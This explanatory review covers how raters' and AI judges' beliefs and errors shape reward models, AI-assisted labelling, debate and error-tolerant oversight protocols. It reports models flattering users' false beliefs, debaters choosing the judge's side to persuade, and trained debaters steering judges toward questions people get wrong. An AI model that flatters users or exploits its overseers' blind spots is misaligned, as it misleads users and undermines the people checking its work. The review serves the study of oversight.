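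These are shares of the inconsistent ratings, so they don't mean that 57 per cent of human feedback is empty. Some of the inconsistency may be reasonable, because PRISM's participants saw up to four replies together, and a plain greeting may deserve a lower score next to better ones.

Ideology and demographic traits hardly predicted which raters would be inconsistent, so the instability that Ghafouri and colleagues measured seems largely separate from the effect of belief that Sap and colleagues found. But that instability can still change the result, since leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of requests. The more consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Their consistency doesn't show that they are more accurate, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look very consistent.

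The effect of vague instructions is harder to measure because a rater can misread them in the same way every time. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, gives the example of OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose raters had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The instruction left open whether to apply the company's standards, their own or the public's. Coyne suspects that such gaps partly explain why raters so often disagree. Two raters who would agree about company policy might label the same answer differently because only one was thinking about that policy.

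### How a split disappears

Developers usually train the reward model, the second model that predicts raters' choices, as if there were one scale of quality that all raters share. On contested questions, this can hide a sharp division. Suppose raters compare two answers about the lower speed limit. Answer A says that it had no effect on serious injuries, and answer B correctly says that it reduced them. Sixty per cent of the raters are doubters like Tom and choose A with probability 0.9. The other 40 per cent choose A with probability 0.2. The share of comparisons that A wins is

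0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

The standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the probability of choosing A depends only on the gap between the two answers' rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B)).

The reward gap that fits these choices is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. It would be the same if every rater chose A 62 per cent of the time. Fitting the two groups separately would give a gap of 2.2 in favour of A for the doubters and 1.4 in favour of B for the others, so 0.49 describes neither group. A model that learns only to maximise this reward will do best by always giving A, which is false.

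Two randomly chosen raters will give the same answer 53 per cent of the time in both the divided population and the mildly favourable one, so measuring agreement between raters doesn't reveal the split. The difference appears only when the same person judges the comparison twice. People would agree with themselves 76 per cent of the time in the divided population, compared with 53 per cent in the mildly favourable one. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the most widely used datasets rarely include such repeats.

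Majority voting makes the problem worse. If three raters judge each comparison and only the majority's choice goes into the data, A wins 68 per cent of the time and the gap grows to 0.74. A larger panel would widen the gap further, even though the raters' opinions haven't changed.

Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in real reward models. When raters had disagreed about a pair of answers, the models favoured one answer about as strongly as when raters had agreed. This happened even when the researchers trained the models on every individual vote instead of the majority's choice. Models that predict a range of rewards for each answer were much better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones. Such a model could show that raters disagree about the speed limit, but not which side is right.

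### From raters' choices to agreeable models

If raters prefer answers that match their own views, training can produce a model that tells people what they already think. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested whether raters have this preference in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers played the user and chose the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to find which features predicted the crowdworkers' choices.

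Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. All the effects were small, with each feature changing an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, a preference that conflicts with favouring agreement only when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues examined that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they wrote a prompt in which a user stated the misconception, then showed crowdworkers two replies. One corrected the user and explained why, and the other supported the mistake as persuasively as possible. The crowdworkers could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, Claude 2's reward model scored the false reply higher than the correction 45 per cent of the time.

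The raters who judged these replies were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, and the researchers did not ask the raters about their own beliefs. Some raters may have held the same misconceptions, but others may have been unable to tell which reply was right. Raters can therefore reward an answer that flatters a user's false belief without holding that belief themselves.

Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began, probably in part because of earlier training on ordinary text and example answers. Using Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of many answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but using a version of the reward model prompted to value truth reduced them more.

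More recent evidence suggests raters are a smaller part of the explanation than many people assumed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) applied one test to three datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used. They argue that agreement is a fault only when the user's claim calls for correction, so they had an AI grader judge both whether each claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

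| Comparisons | Anthropic's dataset | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters in Anthropic's dataset favoured agreement with valid factual claims much more than agreement with invalid moral claims. Some of the pattern Sharma and colleagues found may therefore come from people rightly preferring agreement with true statements, although their analysis treated truthfulness as a separate feature.

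The worrying result comes from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own messages. They favoured agreement most strongly when their moral claims were invalid. Community Alignment, which aimed to capture diverse values, used raters from five countries, and they slightly preferred answers that resisted invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the way each project collected its ratings may explain the difference, but the datasets also contain different conversations. An AI system decided which moral claims were invalid. Its final judgments about inappropriate agreement matched those of a few researchers about 92 per cent of the time, but on a moral question such a match does not show that the judgments were correct.

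Shapira and colleagues' analysis implies that a weak preference can still matter, and the preference can be stronger in particular areas than the average suggests. But sycophancy also has other sources. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played down those values. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, without further training.

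Whatever its causes, the behaviour persisted in models after 2023. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 finding that models from seven families accepted a user's mistaken answer 64 per cent of the time on average when the user stated it as an opinion. People who talk to such models can become surer of their views, and some will also be raters. None of these researchers studied the full loop from raters' beliefs to a model and back to the beliefs of the next raters.

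### Labelling with a model's suggestions

Feedback between a model and its raters is more direct when raters see the model's suggested label before choosing their own. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this setup in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 people who produced more than 7,000 sets of labels. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from group discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people read each excerpt and marked which of 20 themes it contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or not wanting to catch the virus. The themes are open to interpretation, and people working without help agreed with each other only to a low or moderate degree.

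One group labelled the excerpts without help. The other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the screen. They could ignore the suggestions.

| GPT-4's labels that raters also chose | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| By at least three of the five raters | 40% | 81–87% |
| By at least four | 24% | 56–65% |
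| By all five | 8% | 28–38% |

Raters agreed unanimously most often when the labels were highlighted. When the researchers repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from a different model, Llama 3.1, 65 per cent of its labels were chosen by at least three raters.

People who saw suggestions said they understood the task better and felt more confident in their answers. But about 12 per cent of the time, they failed the easy questions included to check basic understanding, the same rate as people without suggestions. Raters with GPT-4's suggestions averaged between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for those without help, though they also had to say how useful the suggestions were.

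GPT-4's suggested labels changed what a reader would conclude from the discussions. Unaided raters found only four excerpts in which someone based a vaccination decision on data. Raters who saw the labels as text found 19, which made a rare motive look like one of the more common ones.

Showing raters GPT-4's suggestions also made the model look far more accurate. The researchers scored its labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses correct labels or adds wrong ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided raters and 0.79 against those of raters who had seen the suggestions.

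Agreement between raters is much weaker evidence of accuracy when they have all seen the same suggestion, because their judgments are no longer independent. Suppose each of five raters adopts the model's label four times out of five, whether or not it is right. A majority will then adopt it 94 per cent of the time. The majority label will therefore be right about as often as the model's, and adding raters will make the two match even more often.

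The assisted labels were not necessarily worse. With 20 themes to remember, raters may have overlooked some that the suggestions correctly identified. GPT-4's labels also matched Llama's (0.62) better than either model's matched those of unaided raters, which could mean that both models were more accurate than the raters or that they made the same mistakes. Schroeder and colleagues had no answer key to tell which. They could have measured how often raters reject a bad label by including deliberately wrong suggestions, much as Saunders and colleagues had people plant errors in summaries.

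The experiment provides little evidence on whether suggestions correct or amplify particular beliefs. Raters were identifying what a speaker had said about vaccines, not whether vaccines work, and the published comparisons don't group raters by their own views. Raters moved toward GPT-4's readings, whatever the reasons for their own. If half of them had started out biased one way and half the other, the labels would have looked less biased, but only because everyone had moved toward the same model's readings.

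AI suggestions don't always have so much influence. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo asked 18 people to mark events in ambiguous surveillance videos and label them as normal or abnormal. The suggestions made them about 23 per cent faster and increased their agreement, but the variety of labels they used hardly changed. The researchers think the suggestions mainly helped people agree on when an event began and ended. They describe the study as a pilot and don't rule out subtler effects on the labels. Still, it shows why researchers should find out what people agree about before treating higher agreement as progress or a loss.

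### When there is no agreed truth

Many of the questions that divide raters may have no right answer. On those questions, "correcting" a rater means replacing their values with the assistant's. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and as information worth keeping when the task requires people to draw on their beliefs and experience.

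Coyne makes the objection more precise by distinguishing three roles that raters may have. They may stand in for a model's designers, provide evidence about something, or have the authority to decide how the model should behave because they represent the public. InstructGPT's designers openly took the first view. They wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. Raters in this role can be wrong about what the designers want, but their own values are irrelevant.

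Which role makes sense depends largely on the question. On a factual question, such as whether serious injuries fell, a rater's answer is evidence about the world, and an assistant that shows Tom the right date for the bypass takes away nothing he is entitled to keep.

Whether a resident's complaint about "the war on drivers" is offensive is a question of interpretation. Coyne regards offensiveness as determined by a community's own standards, so researchers want to know what proportion of people find the phrase offensive. If 30 per cent do, a unanimous verdict either way is a measurement error. Showing every rater the same AI suggestion would distort the measurement even if the suggestion matched the majority view. Quality here should not be judged by whether raters agree with each other or with the designers' labels.

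Once people know the facts, there may be no further standard for settling a question of value, such as whether fewer injuries are worth slower journeys. Coyne thinks designers can then impose their own preference or let a representative group decide, but can't treat the raters' answers as evidence of a truth. If an assistant gets Ruth and Tom to agree on this question, it has persuaded at least one of them without correcting either.

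The objection is strong against using accuracy or agreement to judge every kind of feedback, but it is a weaker defence of disagreement in general. The person who scored one greeting at 10, 50 and 100 was not expressing a value, and neither is someone who has misread the instructions. A reward model that preserved every difference between raters would also preserve the differences caused by inconsistency and misreading.

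Contested questions also tend to mix facts with values. Tom may oppose the lower limit because he thinks it saved nobody. If he learns that it did save lives and changes his verdict, the assistant has corrected a false belief and left his values unchanged. The racist-beliefs scale that Sap and colleagues used partly covers values and partly covers the factual question of whether racial inequality exists. Treating every disagreement on such a subject as a difference in perspective would protect factual mistakes along with moral disagreement.

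Conversely, a factual question can involve a value judgment. Who won the 2020 American presidential election is a matter of fact, but Coyne argues that the public should have a say in whether a model answers that question or declines to discuss it. He recommends separating the parts of a judgment and asking suitable raters about each. For the speed limit, people with relevant knowledge would assess the injuries and a representative group would judge the trade-off, with AI help for the first question and perhaps none for the second. Coyne leaves open who should decide how much each answer counts in training.

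## AI judges that are given or shown a belief

Human judgments are slow and expensive, so developers often use a model as the judge. A model is under no social pressure to hold a belief, which might make it easier to correct than a person. But it may have picked up mistakes in training, and its instructions can introduce more. Models can already correctly answer most questions that experimenters can score, so researchers who want to study a mistaken AI judge usually have to create one. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. both did this alongside their human experiments and reached different conclusions.

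### Judges modelled on the COVID-19 participants

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the profiles of people from their human study. Each prompt assigned the model one person's age, gender, education, income, religion, politics and the kind of place they grew up in. It also listed that person's yes-or-no answers to 13 questions, such as whether the virus was man-made and whether hydroxychloroquine is an effective treatment. The model judged debates between two other copies of GPT-4o about the same claims people had judged.

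GPT-4o was right 78.5 per cent of the time after debate when it was given a profile and 69.8 per cent of the time without one, compared with 70.1 per cent for people. In the debates that produced the 78.5 per cent figure, the debaters had also seen the profile and had been told to use it to their advantage. Accuracy was 77.3 per cent when the debaters hadn't seen the profile, so knowing the judge's beliefs apparently didn't help them mislead the judge.

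Rahman and colleagues conclude that judges with human-like personas could help supervise advanced AI. But the prompts that gave the judge a persona also told it to treat evidence as verified only if it came with a source address, and to challenge claims that had no citation. The default prompt mentioned sources but didn't include these rules, which might improve accuracy even without a persona.

The profiles also didn't make GPT-4o judge debates more like the people it was imitating. It gave the same verdict as the human judge on 67.9 per cent of claims without a profile and 66.1 per cent with one. If the model's errors were unrelated to the person's, their accuracies would lead them to agree on about 58 per cent of claims without a profile and 61 per cent with one. The model with a profile was therefore more accurate but, if anything, resembled the person less. In consultancy, however, the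 profile raised agreement from 52.2 to 64.7 per cent.

The prompts asked for a verdict only at the end, so nobody can calculate how many mistaken judges the debates corrected. There may have been few mistakes to correct, since the human sceptics were hardly more wrong about these claims than anyone else.

### Judges told to hold a false belief

Carro and colleagues told each AI judge to hold a true or false general belief about the debate topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had existed or that they never had. They instructed the judge to answer authentically from that perspective, but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Each judge answered before and after the debate, and the table shows the percentage of right answers each time.

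| Judge | No assigned belief | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 89.9 → 94.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 |

Debate amplified whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 had been told to hold. Consultancy moved it away from that belief, raising its accuracy from 11 to 21 per cent when the belief was false and lowering it from 92 to 75 per cent when the belief was true. The model seems to have deferred to the consultant, which pulls accuracy toward 50 per cent when the consultant is wrong half the time.

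The changes under consultancy were statistically significant, but Claude's changes under debate were not. Including the other runs strengthens the evidence for amplification. When Claude read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, its accuracy fell from 14.6 to 5.6 per cent with a false belief and rose from 88.9 to 96.5 per cent with a true one. In seven further sets of debates, accuracy rose by an average of 4 to 8 points for judges with true beliefs and fell by 2 to 13 points for judges with false ones.

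GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern more strongly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with either belief, but with a false belief Gemini was still wrong four times out of five after the debate.

Carro and colleagues also tried to change the beliefs of three small open models by altering their internal activity. They recorded a model's activity while it played characters such as a physicist or someone afraid of flying, then held its activity close to one of those patterns while it judged. The models' answers matched the intended belief 58 per cent of the time with this method, compared with 76 per cent with a written instruction. Combining both methods with a description of a character had a strong effect on Qwen2.5-7B. When the model was given a false belief, its accuracy fell from 30.7 to 4.1 per cent after debate, and it corrected none of its mistakes.

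These small models were poor judges even without an assigned belief. Gemma 3 4B was right 67.7 per cent of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 27.3 per cent when it came second. Verdicts this sensitive to order are weak evidence of how beliefs respond to arguments.

### Playing a part

Without an assigned belief, the five larger models answered at least 84 per cent of the questions correctly before any debate. When one of them scored 13 per cent with an assigned belief, it probably still had the knowledge and was answering as instructed. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may treat staying in character as conflicting with changing its answer, so some of their results may reflect how models resolve conflicting instructions.

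The debates may have led Claude and GPT-5.2 to give more wrong answers by helping them imitate someone with the belief they were given, without persuading them. The debaters had to argue from the general belief that matched their side, which would have shown the judge which answer suited its part. Similarly, an actor who knows that the lower speed limit worked but has to answer questions as Tom, who doubts it, may not know at first what Tom would say about the bypass. After hearing one debater argue Tom's side, the actor can imitate Tom better and will give more wrong answers, while still believing what he did before.

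The mistakes that models made without being assigned a belief offer one way to check whether an assigned belief behaves like a real one. The published percentages give these counts for the five larger models and for the people in the same study who held a false general belief.

| Judges who read a debate | Wrong at first | Of these, right afterwards | Right at first | Of these, wrong afterwards |
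|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, no assigned belief | 115 | 42 (37%) | 865 | 41 (5%) |
| AI models, assigned false belief | 877 | 113 (13%) | 113 | 91 (81%) |
| People with a false general belief | 103 | 34 (33%) | 40 | 11 (28%) |

The models corrected 37 per cent of their own mistakes, which is about the rate for people and nearly three times the rate for mistakes made under an assigned false belief. The figure is rough because rates ranged from 18 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 63 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and because the five models answered the same questions, so their mistakes are not independent. Some of those mistakes may also have been guesses, which are easier to give up than beliefs. Still, the comparison suggests that assigned beliefs are a poor substitute for real ones, and that debate may correct an AI judge's real mistakes more often than the results for assigned beliefs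 imply.

The models' confidence also depended more on whether an answer matched the assigned belief than on whether it was correct. In the runs with several judges, they were about 10 points more confident in answers that matched the belief than in those that didn't, but only 3.5 points more confident in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Judges with a false belief were therefore less confident when they were right, so a developer who kept only their most confident verdicts would discard many of the correct ones.

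### Why the two studies disagree

GPT-4o did fairly well in both studies. When it was assigned a belief, its accuracy in Carro and colleagues' debates rose whether the belief was true or false. Much of the apparent conflict between the studies therefore comes from comparing Rahman and colleagues' results for GPT-4o with Carro and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 4, the model they studied most closely.

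The questions also differed. General beliefs had little bearing on the COVID-19 claims, whereas Carro and colleagues' questions followed from such beliefs, so an assigned false belief could mislead the judge much more. They also gave the judge a single belief that bore directly on the answer, while a COVID-19 profile mixed true and false beliefs with personal details.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge new information, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. The COVID-19 debaters could cite web pages, some of which may have been new to GPT-4o. The debaters in the other study had no special sources, and the judges probably already knew most of the facts.

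They also suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to the debaters, which were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The COVID-19 results count against this as a general rule, because GPT-4o judged copies of itself and still did better with debate than with consultancy. No experiment has yet varied the models, questions and methods of assigning beliefs separately, so the relative importance of these explanations is unknown.

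### Debaters that choose the judge's side

In both studies, the researchers assigned each debater a side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, let the models choose their own. They asked four models about 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, repeating each question five times and also rewording it. They treated a model's most common answer as its belief and kept the 145 questions that all four models answered consistently. Then they told each model about a judge who would probably disagree with it and asked which side it wanted to defend. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might have to persuade a vindictive judge who approved of vigilantes.

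The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own when given a description of the judge, but rarely departed from their stated beliefs without one. Having an opponent didn't reliably keep them closer to those beliefs. The two OpenAI models switched sides more often in debate than in consultancy, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did the opposite.

This is a problem for the original debate proposal, which lets both debaters defend the same answer. If they know that Tom doubts the speed limit, both might argue that it failed, and neither would mention the evidence that could correct him. The experiment didn't test this, because the second debater always had to take the opposite side. Still, its results give designers a reason to assign sides or hide the judge's views.

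The models then argued before Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be objective and given no persona. All four were more persuasive when defending what they believed, and Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But Haiku chose the same side of a question 78 to 86 per cent of the time, whichever models were arguing. Some sides may have been stronger, or Haiku may have had its own opinions. If its opinions resembled the debaters', a model defending its own belief would usually have been on the side Haiku already favoured, and would have won more often without arguing any better.

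A second comparison gives some support to that explanation. GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model without being told what the model believed, and it tended to rate those written against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant.

### Earlier verdicts and scores

An AI judge can also acquire something like a prior belief from an earlier assessment of the work it is judging. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges on five sets of tasks. The judges could use tools to check whether another AI system had completed a task. All four were susceptible to a false earlier verdict, which led judges to reverse up to 40 per cent of the verdicts they had got right without it.

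Earlier scores have a similar effect. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier scores shifted the ratings of seven out of eight AI judges. The average shift ranged from almost nothing to 0.7 points on a 0-to-5 scale. On company data that people had labelled, a wrong earlier label blocked 48 per cent of error corrections and flipped 10.18 per cent of correct judgments.

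Some deference to an earlier verdict is reasonable, because a competent reviewer's opinion is evidence. But a judge that can check the work itself should rarely give up a correct verdict. These results mean that a second AI judge is a much weaker check if it has seen the first one's conclusion, just as human raters were no longer independent of GPT-4 once they had seen its suggested labels.

### Taking sides on open questions

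A model acting as a judge may favour one side even when it has not been assigned a belief or shown an earlier verdict. For *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions on which people disagree, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music and whether parallel universes exist. They put these to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and always allowed a neutral answer or a tie.

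The models were mostly neutral when they answered controversial questions directly. The share of neutral verdicts was 79 to 96 percentage points lower, depending on the model, when they compared two written answers on opposite sides, and 35 to 75 points lower after a debate. Newer models have since replaced these and may behave differently.

A judge may declare a winner because one answer is better argued, without taking a position on the question. Radharapu and colleagues found that the judges did pay attention to reasoning and presentation. The researchers also think that the judges kept their initial stance whichever models were debating, because the rate of ties depended almost entirely on the judge: Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8 to 11 per cent of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62 to 65 per cent. These rates show how readily each model picks a winner, but they don't show that it always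 picks the same side.

Whatever the reason for the verdicts, a model trained on them could learn to take sides on questions that the judge would call debatable if asked directly.

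## Panels and protocols designed around evaluators' errors

Both people and AI judges often keep a false belief after hearing good arguments against it. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. Some researchers accept that they can't remove this bias and look for procedures that could reach the right answer despite it. The simplest is to ask several judges and combine their verdicts. Other procedures limit how much a mistaken judge can affect the outcome, or use the pattern of people's disagreements to estimate how much of each person's verdict comes from their viewpoint.

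### Random errors and shared errors

Adding judges to a panel removes random errors, such as one person misreading a date, because other people will seldom make the same mistake on the same question. It doesn't remove shared (systematic) errors, which push many judges in the same direction. If most people on a panel distrust any figures a city publishes about itself, a larger panel will contain more people who distrust them.

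Suppose every judge is right on 70 per cent of questions. If their errors are all random, each judge has a 70 per cent chance of being right on any question. If their errors are all shared, every judge is right on the same 70 per cent of questions and wrong on the rest. In an intermediate case, each judge might have an 85 per cent chance of being right on four-fifths of the questions and a 10 per cent chance on the other fifth, which also averages 70 per cent. A majority vote gives these results in the three cases.

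| Number of judges | All errors random | Some errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% | 70% |
| 7 | 87% | 79% | 70% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% | 70% |

In the middle column, voting makes the panel nearly perfect on the questions that judges usually get right, but less accurate than a single judge on the others. On the difficult fifth of the questions, one judge is right 10 per cent of the time and a panel of seven is right 0.3 per cent of the time. The accuracy of individual judges doesn't show which column applies, so a researcher has to check whether judges are wrong on the same questions.

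People who judge debates seem to share some errors. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that presentation unrelated to the evidence moved the verdicts of 369 human judges by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

AI judges can share nearly all their errors, especially when they are copies of one model. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how strongly errors coincided across repeated verdicts from the same model, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). The score was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models on a deliberately tricky test, and about 0.7 for the MiniMax models. Taking more votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy only slightly, from 46.3 per cent with one vote to 47.5 with three and 48.2 with five. Panels of different models also did worse than they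 would have if their errors had been independent.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar overlap between different systems' errors. None of the juries it tested clearly beat the most accurate single judge. On 83 questions that one of the judges had confidently got wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer 82 times.

### A debate that allows for human error

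In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) describes UK AISI's sketch of an error-tolerant debate protocol. He treats the human judge as an oracle, a source that the procedure can consult but can't look inside, and assumes it is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. One debater, Alice, tries to establish a claim, and her opponent, Bob, tries to refute it.

1. Alice and Bob break the claim down into smaller questions that a person can answer.
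2. Bob chooses a rule that picks out which of the person's answers he will overrule.
3. The rule may cover no more than a fraction ε of all questions, counted by how often they arise.
4. Whenever the debate reaches a question the rule covers, Bob substitutes any answer he likes. On every other question, the person's answer stands.

If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only when some argument for her claim survives whichever answers Bob overrules.

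This helps when Alice defends a falsehood that looks true only because people are wrong about certain questions. If those questions make up no more than ε of the total, Bob can overrule people's answers to all of them and supply the right ones, without persuading anybody that they were mistaken. In an ordinary debate about the speed limit, a debater who cites the city's records may lose because Tom distrusts them, but here Bob could overrule that distrust.

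The procedure's protection against false claims also lets Bob defeat true ones that have little support. If Alice truthfully argues that the lower limit cut injuries, but her case depends on a single question about when the bypass opened, Bob can change that answer and win. To prevent this, she would need a good deal of separate support, perhaps from hospital admissions, insurance claims and comparisons with other cities.

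Bob's rule would have to cover far more possible questions than he could write down. Irving suggests taking a snapshot of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Cliff returns to his original state after every answer, so he can't adjust the rule as the debate goes on. Sampling other questions would show whether he overrules too many. But Cliff would need to have worked out much of the debate in advance, which could be very hard, and Irving is unsure how to fix this.

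### Which questions the error rate covers

A limit of 1 per cent means little unless it is clear which questions it covers. Irving considers both the questions people ordinarily encounter and those that trained debaters end up asking them.

People's error rate on ordinary questions could be very different from their error rate in debates. Suppose they are wrong on 1,000 of the 100,000 questions they might ordinarily encounter. Debaters who learn from winning and losing may discover some of those 1,000 and steer every debate toward them. Nearly every answer people give in debates would then be wrong, even though their error rate on ordinary questions would still be 1 per cent.

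Measuring people's accuracy on the questions debaters actually ask avoids that mismatch, and researchers could identify those questions by watching debates. But people would then have to correctly answer 99 per cent of the questions that skilled opponents choose to put to them, which is a much stronger assumption. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a similar effect in research by AI systems, where the errors that remain after training on human approval tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

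Wei Dai, a cryptographer who commented on the proposal, asked how anyone could check ε by experiment, since many important questions have no known right answers to compare with people's answers. Irving replied with roughly two options. In some cases, researchers can get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on teams of experts with plenty of time, and compare those with ordinary answers. This also requires knowing which questions to sample, which he admitted is hard. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the procedure stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. He called this second option "not amazing" in substance, but expected researchers would have to set several safety limits this way.

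The comparison with experts would miss errors that experts share with everyone else, so it would give a minimum for the error rate, when the protocol needs a maximum. Choosing ε by what keeps the procedure useful doesn't measure human error. If ε is set below 2 per cent because the procedure stops being useful there, but people are wrong on 5 per cent of questions, the guarantee fails without any sign that it has.

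Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive. He imagined a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops running. Questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could overrule every one of them. In the speed limit example, questions about one city's roads are likewise far less than 1 per cent of the questions people face, so Bob may be able to overrule all of Alice's separate sources, however many she has. Irving's reply didn't address this objection, which seems at least as serious as the problem of measurement.

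The protocol in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* tests a single claim by an AI system, rather than counting errors across a population of questions. A person checks details of the claim, accepts it after enough checks have passed, and rejects it as soon as one fails. For a conference schedule, the person might check whether a randomly chosen speaker is booked in two rooms at once. Because the choice is random, a bad schedule has a known chance of failing the check, however cleverly the system defends it.

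Adding checks catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. If a false claim has at most a 52 per cent chance of passing each check, including the times when the person makes a mistake, it will pass ten checks at most about once in 700 attempts. But if the person wrongly fails a sound detail 2 per cent of the time, a true claim will pass all ten only 82 per cent of the time, even if the system answers every query well.

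This guarantee applies to each claim separately, so debaters can't defeat it by steering toward unusual claims. It still requires a limit on how often the person errs in each check, whatever the AI system has said beforehand. It also requires a claim that people can test by random sampling or another reliable method. A schedule can be tested this way, but most arguments about whether a policy worked can't, because someone has to judge what the details show as a whole.

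### Voting after a debate

Researchers can test whether several ordinary judges do better than one without such guarantees. Carro and colleagues did this by sorting 216 of their human judges into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate separately and never discussed it as a group. The researchers compared each group's vote before the debate with its vote afterwards. They also tried weighting each person's vote by the confidence that person stated after the debate.

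Accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent with ordinary majority voting and from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent with weighted voting. Both gains were statistically significant. Weighted voting had the highest final accuracy of any procedure the researchers tested with people, but only two more groups were right than with ordinary voting (47 versus 45).

These gains mostly measure the effect of the debate, since the groups voted both before and after it. Comparing the groups with single judges, who were right 58.6 per cent of the time after a debate, gives a better estimate of what voting adds. If three such judges made independent errors, their majority would be right about 63 per cent of the time, almost exactly what the groups achieved. But with only 72 groups, chance could explain the whole difference between the groups and single judges.

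The results look less favourable when split by people's beliefs about the general subject. The table compares judges who held a true general belief with groups in which most members did, and makes the same comparison for false beliefs.

| Accuracy after a debate | True general belief | False general belief |
|---|---|---|
| Single judges | 70% | 44% |
| Majority vote of three | 83% | 42% |
| Weighted vote of three | 86% | 44% |

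Voting made groups with mostly true beliefs more accurate but didn't help groups with mostly false ones. The accuracy gap between them was 42 points, compared with 26 points for single judges. People with a false belief were still wrong more often than right after the debate, so combining their votes couldn't be expected to correct their shared errors.

The debate itself did help the mostly mistaken groups, raising the number with the right answer under weighted voting from 7 to 16 of 36. A developer who recruited judges from only one side of a question could therefore find that debate improved results but extra judges added nothing.

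### Keeping only confident verdicts

A developer could also discard uncertain judgments instead of giving them less weight. With human judges, the confidence threshold of 85 described earlier raised accuracy to 75 per cent but discarded most verdicts. A threshold of 75 raised it to 74 per cent. Verdicts with confidence below 85 were right about 56 per cent of the time, so they contained a little information.

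Filtering verdicts by confidence works only when more confident verdicts are more likely to be correct. In Carro and colleagues' study, consultancy made judges more confident without making them more accurate. A confidence threshold that is useful for debate could therefore select many false verdicts when judges have heard only one side.

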